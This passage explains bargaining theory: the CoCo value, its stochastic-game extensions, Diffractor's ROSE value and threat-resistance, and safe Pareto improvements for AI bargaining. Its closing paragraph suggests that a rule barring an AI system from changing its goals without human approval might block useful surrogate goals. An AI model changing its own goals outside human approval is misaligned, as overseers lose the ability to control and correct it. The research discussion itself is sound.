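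With a curved frontier, the exchange rate changes from point to point, and most points fail the test. Suppose player 2 can get at most 1 − x² when player 1 gets x. At (0.8, 0.36), player 1 is doing well, and further gains for player 1 mean large losses for player 2. The calculation gives about (0.51, 0.82), which the players cannot reach. It returns its starting point only at about (0.58, 0.67), which is again Nash's solution. The two match because the slope of the frontier makes the players' gains worth the same number of credits where the product of the gains is largest, and the CoCo value gives an equal split when neither side has an advantage.

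The result does not depend on how either player measures utility. If player 1 multiplies every payoff by 100, each unit is worth a hundredth as many credits, and the two changes cancel.

For games with more players, Diffractor also required every coalition to divide its payoffs in the same way, at the same exchange rates, in its imagined conflict with everyone else, and proved that the solutions are exactly those Harsanyi had found in 1963. Harsanyi started from Nash's bargaining rule and looked for a version without a fixed disagreement point, while Diffractor started from the CoCo value and looked for a version without money. Their agreement suggests that the construction is natural, but both approaches use threats in the same way, so it is not independent evidence that the outcome is fair.

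Harsanyi proved that a solution exists when payoffs have upper and lower limits, the players' payoffs can vary independently, and the efficient frontier has no corners. He thought corners could be handled by approximating them with smooth curves. According to Harsanyi, the solution is unique in two-player games, pure bargaining games and games with transferable utility, but other games may have several solutions. Diffractor looked in Harsanyi's work for an example of a game with several solutions and did not find one.

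Rachmilevitch returned to the CoCo value in two papers in 2025. One develops a similar split into cooperative and competitive parts for bargaining problems. The other examines when the CoCo value matches the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium, looking at zero-sum games and games of common interest. In a zero-sum game the team part is always zero, so the CoCo value is the minimax value, which every equilibrium also gives. In a game of common interest the advantage part is zero, and the CoCo value is the pair of payoffs in the best cell of the table. That cell is an equilibrium, but there may also be worse equilibria. For example, if two players each receive 2 for meeting at A and 1 for meeting at B, meeting at B is also an equilibrium.

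### Learning programs

The games described so far end after one round. In a stochastic game, the players move between situations, called states, and their actions affect both what they earn now and which state comes next. Computer scientists use such games to study programs that learn to act alongside others. A common method, Q-learning, estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each state and corrects the estimates with experience.

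*Coco-Q* (Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues, 2013) adapted this method to two players who can make side payments. At each state, the algorithm builds a payoff table in which each cell contains the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the next state. It then uses the table's CoCo value as the new estimate of the state's value to each player, and repeats.

Sodomka and colleagues proved that the estimates converge, which earlier methods did not guarantee for games that mix cooperation and conflict. According to *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023), Nash-Q, which looks for a Nash equilibrium at each state, converges only under very special conditions, and Correlated-Q, which uses a broader kind of equilibrium, has similar problems. The CoCo value avoids these problems because its calculation splits into two easier ones.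 The sum of the players' values is updated by the rule for a single decision-maker, the difference is updated by the rule for a zero-sum game, and each converges to a single answer.

Chen, Richley and colleagues (2026) substantially developed the 2023 paper, which extends the approach to any number of players. They found two reasonable ways to do this. HS-S calculates each coalition's threat power over the entire future and then applies Kohlberg and Neyman's formula. Coco-S applies the formula again at each state, as Coco-Q does. The two methods always agree for two players but can differ for three.

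In their example, only player 1 can act. Player 1 can stay put, which gives everyone zero, or move permanently to a state that gives the three players 1, −2 and 1 per round. Each round counts half as much as the one before. HS-S gives the players 4/3, −5/3 and 1/3, while Coco-S gives them 5/4, −7/4 and 1/2. Player 3 does better under Coco-S because players 1 and 2 together can threaten to stay put for only one round at a time, after which the calculation assumes that everyone returns to the agreed values. Under HS-S, they can threaten to stay put forever.

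Either method can be defended as the right extension. Only HS-S satisfies versions of Kohlberg and Neyman's axioms for stochastic games. Coco-S violates balanced threats, but its value at each state follows from the choices there and the values of the next states, so it yields a schedule of payments that can be justified at each step. Chen and colleagues prove that Coco-S has a single solution for all two-player games and for three-player games with two states. They conjecture that it has a single solution in general, and their numerical checks with up to four players and eight states support the conjecture.

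They compared the methods on several small games, most of them races across a grid. In an escape game, two of three players must hold a lever, at a cost of 1 each, while the third leaves and earns 10. Both methods find this plan and use side payments to give each player 2.67. In a grid game called Coordination, player B starts closest to a goal, and players A and C need B to wait while they get past.

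| | Player A | Player B | Player C | Total paid to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-S | 62.0 | 161.6 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Coco-S | 49.8 | 185.9 | 49.8 | 88.3 |

B is in the strongest position under both methods, but the size of its advantage and the timing of the payments differ. On the first move, when B waits for the others, B pays them a small amount under HS-S, whereas they pay B 15.2 under Coco-S, which is easier to explain to the players.

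Correlated-Q converged in only two of the games. In one of them, a four-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, it sent all the players toward a shared goal that only one could reach, and they earned an average of 24. Under the two CoCo-style methods, each player went to a separate goal and they earned far more.

These results are better evidence about the values than about learning. Chen and colleagues gave every method the full rules of each game and calculated the answers directly, so no program had to discover the payoffs through play or decide whether to honor a payment. Most of the games also lacked discounting, which the convergence proofs require.

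Size is another obstacle, because the number of coalitions doubles with each added player. With 12 players there are 4,096. Chen and colleagues drew 3,000 random samples instead, which cut the running time from 160 to 101 seconds for HS-S and from 386 to 240 seconds for Coco-S. The largest errors were 0.33 and 0.13, respectively, in a game where the players earned 1 or −2 per round. Sampling should save much more time with 30 players, when there are over a billion coalitions, but Chen and colleagues did not test games of that size.

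## The objection that the value rewards threats, and the ROSE value, 2022 to 2026

All of these extensions keep some version of the advantage game, so the players still divide the money by imagining a fight in which hurting the other side counts as much as helping their own. Diffractor, who had extended the CoCo value to games without money, came to see this as a serious fault and proposed a replacement.

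### Paying people not to cause harm

Diffractor describes the problem in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. Suppose Alice acquires an option that costs her nothing to use, that Bob would pay $1,000 to avoid, and that he cannot counter. The team game doesn't change, because the best outcome is still for her not to use it. But she can now get $1,000 further ahead in the advantage game, and half of that goes to her. If both players had zero before, the CoCo value moves from (0, 0) to (500, −500). If the option would cost Bob $1 million instead, Alice would gain $500,000.

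People who agree to use the CoCo value therefore have a reason to invent ways of hurting each other, even if they never intend to use them. This incentive isn't visible in the hot-dog game because the worst a seller can do is compete for customers.

One reader replied that people's dislike of threats does not show that the solution is wrong. The reader argued that this dislike comes partly from empathy, which people's payoffs should already include. People also dislike threats because morality is a kind of bargain they have already made, and talk of threats seems to reopen it.

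This may explain the discomfort, but it doesn't remove the incentive to develop threats. Suppose each player can develop a $1,000 threat for $100. Doing so leaves a player $400 better off, whatever the other does. If both do it, the threats cancel out and each has wasted $100. They could avoid the waste by signing an agreement before either starts, but only if each can tell what the other is building.

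### The case against action monotonicity

Diffractor traces the problem to action monotonicity, the Kalais' axiom that giving a player extra actions never hurts that player. The counterexample is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Another post, *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, assigns payoffs to the game. If both go straight, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, both get zero.

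Suppose player 1's car never had a steering wheel. A sensible opponent will swerve, and the payoffs will be (5, −1). Gaining a steering wheel makes player 1 worse off, because the opponent can then reasonably ask for a coin toss to decide who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average. The CoCo value is (2, 2) in both cases, because even when player 1 cannot swerve, the calculation includes player 2's threat to crash, which would leave neither driver ahead.

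Diffractor finds the same mistake in the Kalais' uniqueness proof, which reduces a player to one hostile strategy and then restores the others. It might make sense to pay someone who, through bad luck, can only cause harm, but that doesn't mean the same person deserves as much when they also have harmless options.

The Kalais' story about the sprinklers supports keeping the axiom. A driver without a steering wheel is much like a neighbor with a broken sprinkler, and a rule that rewards either gives people a reason to break their own equipment. Diffractor specifies that the driver is not at fault, but a payoff table does not show whether an option is missing because of an accident or sabotage. Giving up the axiom therefore replaces one bad incentive with another. A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* said it would be better to decide which axioms are dispensable before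 having a motive to drop one.

### Falling back on an equilibrium

Diffractor's first repair keeps the equal division of the surplus but changes the disagreement point. Diffractor suggests replacing threats that the players would regret if talks failed with a correlated equilibrium, in which each player acts on a shared random signal, like a traffic light, and neither gains by disobeying it.

The hot-dog game has only one correlated equilibrium, with both sellers at the beach, so the repair gives them (440, 240), the same as the CoCo value. In the up/down game, where player 1 can act to earn $1 and give player 2 $5, the repair gives (1, 5) instead of the CoCo value of (3, 3).

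Most games have many correlated equilibria. In Chicken, the same driver can always swerve, or the drivers can toss a coin to decide who does. All of these arrangements already reach the largest possible total, 4, so there is no surplus to divide, and the rule permits any division from (5, −1) to (−1, 5). With more than two players, it is also unclear what a coalition should expect to earn, because the outsiders might act as a team or individually. Diffractor called the proposal dissatisfying and asked readers for alternatives.

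One commenter defended hostile fallbacks by appealing to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses in advance the policy that does best overall. Such an agent might commit to going straight in Chicken if talks fail, because the commitment gets it a better deal. The policy is then sensible even if carrying out the threat would hurt the agent. The commenter also suggested basing the disagreement point on what actually happens when negotiations fail, but acknowledged that this is hard to observe when negotiations usually succeed.

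### When only one player can act

Diffractor's second proposal, later in 2022, was the ROSE value, short for Random-Order Surplus Extraction. Its main requirement is threat-resistance, which means that the division stays the same if every player is given buttons that destroy the other players' payoffs. Pressing a button doesn't reduce the player's own payoff and can accompany any other move. Diffractor explained to a reader that the buttons can differ in strength, so one player might have a powerful button and another a useless one.

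In the simplest case, only player 1 can act. The ROSE value gives player 1 the highest payoff that any of their actions would give them, and player 2 gets the rest of the largest possible combined payoff. In effect, player 2 pays player 1 just enough to choose the action that maximizes the combined payoff.

In the Kalais' example, player 1 can spend $1 to give player 2 $101. Player 1 can get zero by doing nothing, so the ROSE value is (0, 100), and player 2 only reimburses the $1.

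Diffractor proves that no other answer to such games meets five conditions. The rule must be efficient, ignore redundant actions, resist threats, and give each player at least what they can guarantee alone. It must also satisfy action monotonicity for the player who acts. The $101 example shows how the proof works:

1. Start with a different game, in which player 1 can either spend the $1 or press a new button that gives (0, 100). Player 1 can guarantee zero, player 2 gets at least 100 whatever happens, and the total is never more than 100. The value must be (0, 100).
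2. Give player 1 the means to destroy either player's payoff at no cost. By threat-resistance, the value does not change.
3. Restore the option of doing nothing, which gives (0, 0). Player 1 could already get that result by pressing the new button and destroying player 2's $100, so the option is redundant and the value stays the same.
4. Remove the new button and the means of destruction. Losing actions cannot help player 1, who can still get zero by doing nothing. Player 1's value is therefore still zero, and by efficiency player 2's is still 100.

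Only the original game remains, so its value is (0, 100).

Under a more obvious rule, which takes player 1's favorite action as the fallback and splits any further gains equally, tiny changes in payoffs could have large effects. Suppose player 1 can choose between (10, 0) and (9.99, 100). The fallback is (10, 0), and player 1 gets about $60. If the second option paid player 1 two cents more, it would become the fallback, and player 1 would get only $10.01. The ROSE value gives player 1 about $10 in both cases.

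### Taking turns to go first

When both players can act, Diffractor imagines that a coin toss decides who goes first, and calls the game that follows an initiative game. The first player commits to a strategy, expecting the second to respond selfishly, but can pay the second just enough to choose the response with the largest total payoff. If a different pair of strategies would do better still, the second player offers the first the same payoff as before to switch to it, and keeps the extra gain. The ROSE value is the average of the results from the two possible orders.

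In the hot-dog game, suppose seller 1 goes first and commits to the beach. Seller 2 would earn $100 by going there too, but only $80 at the airport. Seller 1 pays seller 2 $20 to take the airport, so seller 1 ends up with $580 and seller 2 with $100.

If seller 2 goes first, it also commits to the beach. Seller 1 would earn $300 there and $240 at the airport, so seller 2 pays seller 1 $60 to go to the airport, and keeps $140. The sellers could earn more in total by trading places, so seller 1 offers to leave seller 2 with the same $140 if it moves to the airport. Seller 1 then takes the beach and keeps $540.

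The average of (580, 100) and (540, 140) is (560, 120), which is the ROSE value.

For the general formula, let M be the largest total in the game. If player 1 commits to a strategy s, player 1 can extract

S1(s) = (largest total after s) − (player 2's best payoff after s).

S2 is the corresponding amount for player 2. If each player chooses the strategy that maximizes their own amount, player 1 receives (M + S1 − S2)/2 and player 2 receives (M − S1 + S2)/2. These are the old formulas for bargaining with threats, with the amount each player can extract in place of their payoff at the disagreement point.

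An action that hurts player 2 without changing player 1's own payoff does not help player 1. Using it lowers the total and player 2's best payoff by the same amount, so S1 stays the same. It also doesn't reduce what player 2 can extract, since player 1 has nothing to gain from using it.

Strategies can be mixed, in which case the second player sees the probabilities but not the actual choice. An example from Alex Mennen shows why. In a version of matching pennies, Alice can also pass and take half a point from Bob. If the second player could see the actual choice, Alice would get half a point by going first and a full point by going second, an average of 0.75. But the game's minimax value is 0.5, and hiding the choice brings her average back to that. With this rule, the ROSE value agrees with the CoCo value in every zero-sum game. It also agrees in games where the players' payoffs are always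 equal.

In other games the two can be far apart. The formulas give the following results.

| Game | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Up/down game | (3, 3) | (1, 5) |
| Spend $1 to give $101 | (50, 50) | (0, 100) |
| Costless $1,000 threat | (500, −500) | (0, 0) |
| The same threat, if player 1 would gain $10 by carrying it out | (505, −505) | (10, −10) |
| Hot-dog sellers | (440, 240) | (560, 120) |
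| Chicken | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Chicken, when player 1 cannot swerve | (2, 2) | (5, −1) |

The ROSE value removes the reward for the $1,000 threat, but its hot-dog result seems harsh on Seller 2. Seller 2 is not bluffing about going to the beach, yet gets only $20 of the $280 that the agreement adds.

The Kalais' worry about sabotage also applies to the ROSE value. If both neighbors' sprinklers work, the ROSE value gives each neighbor $3. If neighbor 2's sprinkler is broken, it gives neighbor 1 $1 and neighbor 2 $5, so neighbor 2 gains $2 by breaking their own sprinkler. This incentive is limited, because Diffractor proves that the ROSE value never gives a player more than their highest payoff in the original game. The CoCo value has no such limit.

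Diffractor also relates the ROSE value to a rule by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for dealing with people who disagree about what is fair. If someone proposes to keep $60 of $100 and the other person thinks an equal split is fair, Yudkowsky suggests that the other person accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than the $50 from an equal split, and so gains nothing by being greedy. *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* applies the same idea to Chicken. A player facing a driver who has committed to going straight swerves 97% of the time, so the committed driver averages 1.85, less than the 2 available from a fair coin toss.

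Suppose each hot-dog seller thinks the outcome of going first is fair and blocks the other from getting more. Seller 1 would then get $540 and seller 2 $100, with $40 left unclaimed. Splitting the $40 equally gives the ROSE value.

A commenter on the Chicken post doubted that this policy would stop threats. The threatener and the target face much the same problem, and each would prefer to be the one who commits to a strategy regardless of what the other does.

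### More players and games without money

Diffractor first tried to extend the ROSE value the way others had extended the CoCo value, by pitting each coalition against all the other players and applying the Shapley value. This can give players less than they could guarantee alone. In Diffractor's example, one of the players in a shared house is a bomb that loses $1 if it does not explode. If it explodes, every player gets zero. The bomb can therefore guarantee itself zero, but the calculation gives it almost −$1. Any coalition that includes the bomb has to bear its $1 loss, so almost no coalition gains by including it.

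The final version puts all the players in a random order instead. Suppose players 1 to b − 1 have chosen their strategies, and let V(a, b) be what players a to b can earn together when b chooses next. For the last player, n, V(a, n) is the largest expected total for players a to n. For any earlier player,

V(a, b) = the maximum, over b's strategies, of V(a, b + 1) − V(b + 1, b + 1).

The subtracted term is the least that player b + 1 will accept to join the group. Player b receives the most that players 1 to b can earn together minus the most that players 1 to b − 1 can earn. A player's ROSE value is the average of what the player receives over all possible orders.

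Diffractor proves that this version is efficient, resists the destruction buttons, treats identical players equally and gives each player at least what they can guarantee alone. It also varies smoothly with the payoffs. Only the player who goes first is sure not to lose from extra actions.

For games without money, Diffractor again uses exchange rates taken from the efficient frontier. In the earlier example, player 2 can get at most 1 − x² when player 1 gets x, and both get zero if they disagree. The Nash solution is about (0.58, 0.67), while the ROSE method gives about (0.67, 0.56). If disagreement would instead cost player 1 ten units, the Nash solution, and with it the CoCo equilibrium, moves to about (0.05, 1.00), but the ROSE result stays the same. The disagreement point affects the ROSE result only if it limits the most that one player can ask of the other.

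Some bargaining problems have several ROSE solutions. All are at least as good for both players as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favorite outcome, provided the loser would not rather walk away. Diffractor suggests that the players bargain again over which solution to choose, using each player's worst result from one round as the disagreement point for the next. The range of solutions should shrink quickly, though Diffractor has not proved this. One reader objected that a stubborn player could still threaten to abandon the whole deal over the last small difference.

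### Where threats still pay

The destruction buttons reduce the other player's payoff by the same amount whatever that player does. A conditional threat punishes only some responses, and the ROSE value still partly rewards it. Suppose Bob can choose either 10 for himself and 0 for Alice, or 0 for himself and 6 for Alice. The ROSE value gives Alice 0 and Bob 10. Now suppose Alice can set a trap that reduces Bob's payoff by 100 if he takes the first option. When she goes first, she can set the trap and get 6. Her ROSE value rises to 3, and Bob's falls to 7.

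Alice would gain no more from the trap if it made Bob lose 1,000, because her gain depends on what she gets when he gives in. Diffractor considers this a large improvement on the CoCo value, which gives Alice 8 once she has the trap, but does not consider it immunity to threats.

It is not obvious that a rule should resist all conditional threats. As one commenter pointed out, a homeowner who defends their gold against a thief also makes one of the thief's options worse. Few people would want a rule that ignored the homeowner's ability to defend the gold.

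Another commenter imagined a baker who has already made some bread and can give it to Alice or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays one cent, just enough to make the baker prefer giving it to her. The baker could instead phone Alice before baking and ask her to commit to paying $1.01 for bread made with $1 of ingredients, but would still make a profit of only one cent.

This result depends on how one describes the game. When a seller values an item at $5 and a buyer values it at $13, the ROSE value gives the usual price of $9 if each can refuse to trade except at a price they choose. In the baker's game, Alice has no choices and the baker cannot insist on a price. Real bakers can, but threatening to throw away the bread unless Alice pays is itself a conditional threat.

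Diffractor left several other problems open. The uniqueness proof covers games in which only one player acts. Diffractor later found a similar argument for all two-player games, but thought its axioms were not obvious enough to settle the matter. Nobody has shown that games without money always have a ROSE solution. Unlike the CoCo value, the ROSE value also has no version for games with private information.

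In a later comment, Diffractor announced a stronger rule, found that conditional threats still worked against it, and then reported another rule that provably avoided the problem. Diffractor appears not to have published this last rule. In September 2025, Diffractor's profile listed no newer series on bargaining, and the later posts were about decision theory and related mathematics. Others still recommend the 2022 series. MinusGix, for example, recommended it on the Effective Altruism Forum for its work on avoiding threats.

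### Making conflict less costly

Even a perfect rule would help little if the players disagreed about whether to use it. In the up/down game, player 1 could demand $3 based on the CoCo value while player 2 demanded $5 based on the ROSE value, with only $6 to divide. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that such clashes can happen even among capable agents. Fair demands are safer because more agents will accept them, but an agent that waits to see the other's demand loses the chance to influence it.

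The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, is pursuing safe Pareto improvements, an approach that does not require agreement on fairness. A safe Pareto improvement, an idea from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AI systems could bargain as before but agree that, if talks fail, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

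Another method, giving an agent a surrogate goal, reduces the damage when someone carries out a threat but, unlike the ROSE value, doesn't reduce the reward for making one. Bob could have an AI system bargain for him and design it to care slightly more about some new, otherwise unimportant goal than about what Bob values. Alice would then do best to threaten the new goal. If talks failed and she carried out the threat, Bob would lose nothing he originally cared about. But his system would concede as much as before, so under the CoCo value Alice would still collect her $500.

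Agents may still hesitate to adopt these improvements, because a less harmful form of conflict can encourage agents to demand more, just as insurance can make people careless. One safeguard is for an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part, but the Center notes that this may not be enough. An agent might demand 60% in either case but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. Researchers have not settled which of these two standards the other side should insist on.

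The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early decisions could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid a system from changing its goals without human approval. This precaution is usually sensible, but it would stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no human able to approve the change.
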